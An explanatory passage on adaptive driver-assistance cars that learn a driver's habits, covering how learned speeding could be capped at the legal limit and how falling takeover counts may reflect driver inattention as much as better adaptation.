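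A consistency filter is meant to remove accidental presses and passing moods, but it wouldn't remove habitual law-breaking, which is very consistent. If a driver rolls through the same empty stop sign most mornings, the filter would keep that as an unusually clear preference.

Some systems already let drivers set a speed above the limit or pick a fast style such as Tesla's "Mad Max", which is a deliberate choice they can reverse. A car that has learned a driver's speed repeats it without the driver deciding, including at times when that driver would have slowed down. The Porsche algorithm stores speeds by place without accounting for the weather, so it could use a speed from a dry afternoon on a wet morning. Participants in the study by Haselberger and colleagues rated the comfort of the sporty style at 6.25 out of 10 in dry weather and 5.34 in rain.

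Regulators could also find it hard to detect speeding that a car has learned from its driver. UN rules require manufacturers to report how far people drive with a chosen speed above the detected limit, but it is unclear whether a learned speed would count as chosen.

The simplest protection is to cap the learned speed at the legal limit and ignore any part of a correction above it. In the example of the bend, the learned speed of 17.5 m/s is 63 km/h, so an 80 km/h limit wouldn't affect it. The cap would also leave most preferences about bends, roundabouts and the smoothness of braking unchanged. Drivers who wanted to speed would still have to press the pedal themselves. Engineers could similarly set a minimum following gap, and exclude stop signs and crossings from learning.

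A cap would disappoint some drivers. The car in the motorway study kept strictly to the speed limits. Participants who didn't choose its style rated the comfort of its response to the limits at 1.36 on average, compared with 2.36 among those who did. Vasile and colleagues ask how a car could suit an aggressive driver and still obey traffic law. In some situations it probably can't, and a manufacturer that wants its car to obey the law would have to accept some takeovers.

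### When fewer takeovers are a bad sign

Drivers take over less often when the car has adapted well to them, but also when they stop watching, because they can correct only what they notice. A manufacturer could therefore easily mistake inattention for good adaptation.

Suppose a driver dislikes how the car handles 40 out of 100 junctions. The driver is watching in time to intervene at half of those 40, and always does, so the car logs 20 takeovers. A few months later, it logs 10. The car may now handle the junctions better, or the driver may be looking at a phone more often. To find out, researchers could stage 20 obvious faults, such as slowing down on an empty road, in a simulator or on a test track and count how many the driver corrects.

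| | Disliked junctions | Watching in time | Takeovers | Corrected faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 50% | 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Later, if the car is better | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Later, if the driver is less attentive | 40 | 25% | 10 | 5 of 20 |

The faults are the same each time, so a change in how many the driver corrects must come from the driver. With only 20 faults, a difference between 10 and 5 corrections could be chance for one driver, but the same average difference across 40 drivers would be clear.

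Drivers might also ignore faults because they have become used to the car or have given up correcting it. A camera that tracks their gaze would help to distinguish this from distraction. Another check is to switch some drivers back to the old software without telling them. If takeovers quickly return to the old rate, the new software was probably better, but if they stay low, the drivers have changed. Researchers should also record how far people drive with the system on, in case some have stopped using it.

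Inattention probably doesn't explain the results of the 43-person trial, because the laps were short, the researchers had told participants they were free to correct the car, and satisfaction rose as interventions fell. Over months of commuting, drivers could become less attentive, because a car that has learned their route well gives them little reason to keep watching. They still have to brake when a child runs into the road. A long trial should therefore compare how quickly drivers of the adaptive and standard cars respond to a hazard the car has missed.
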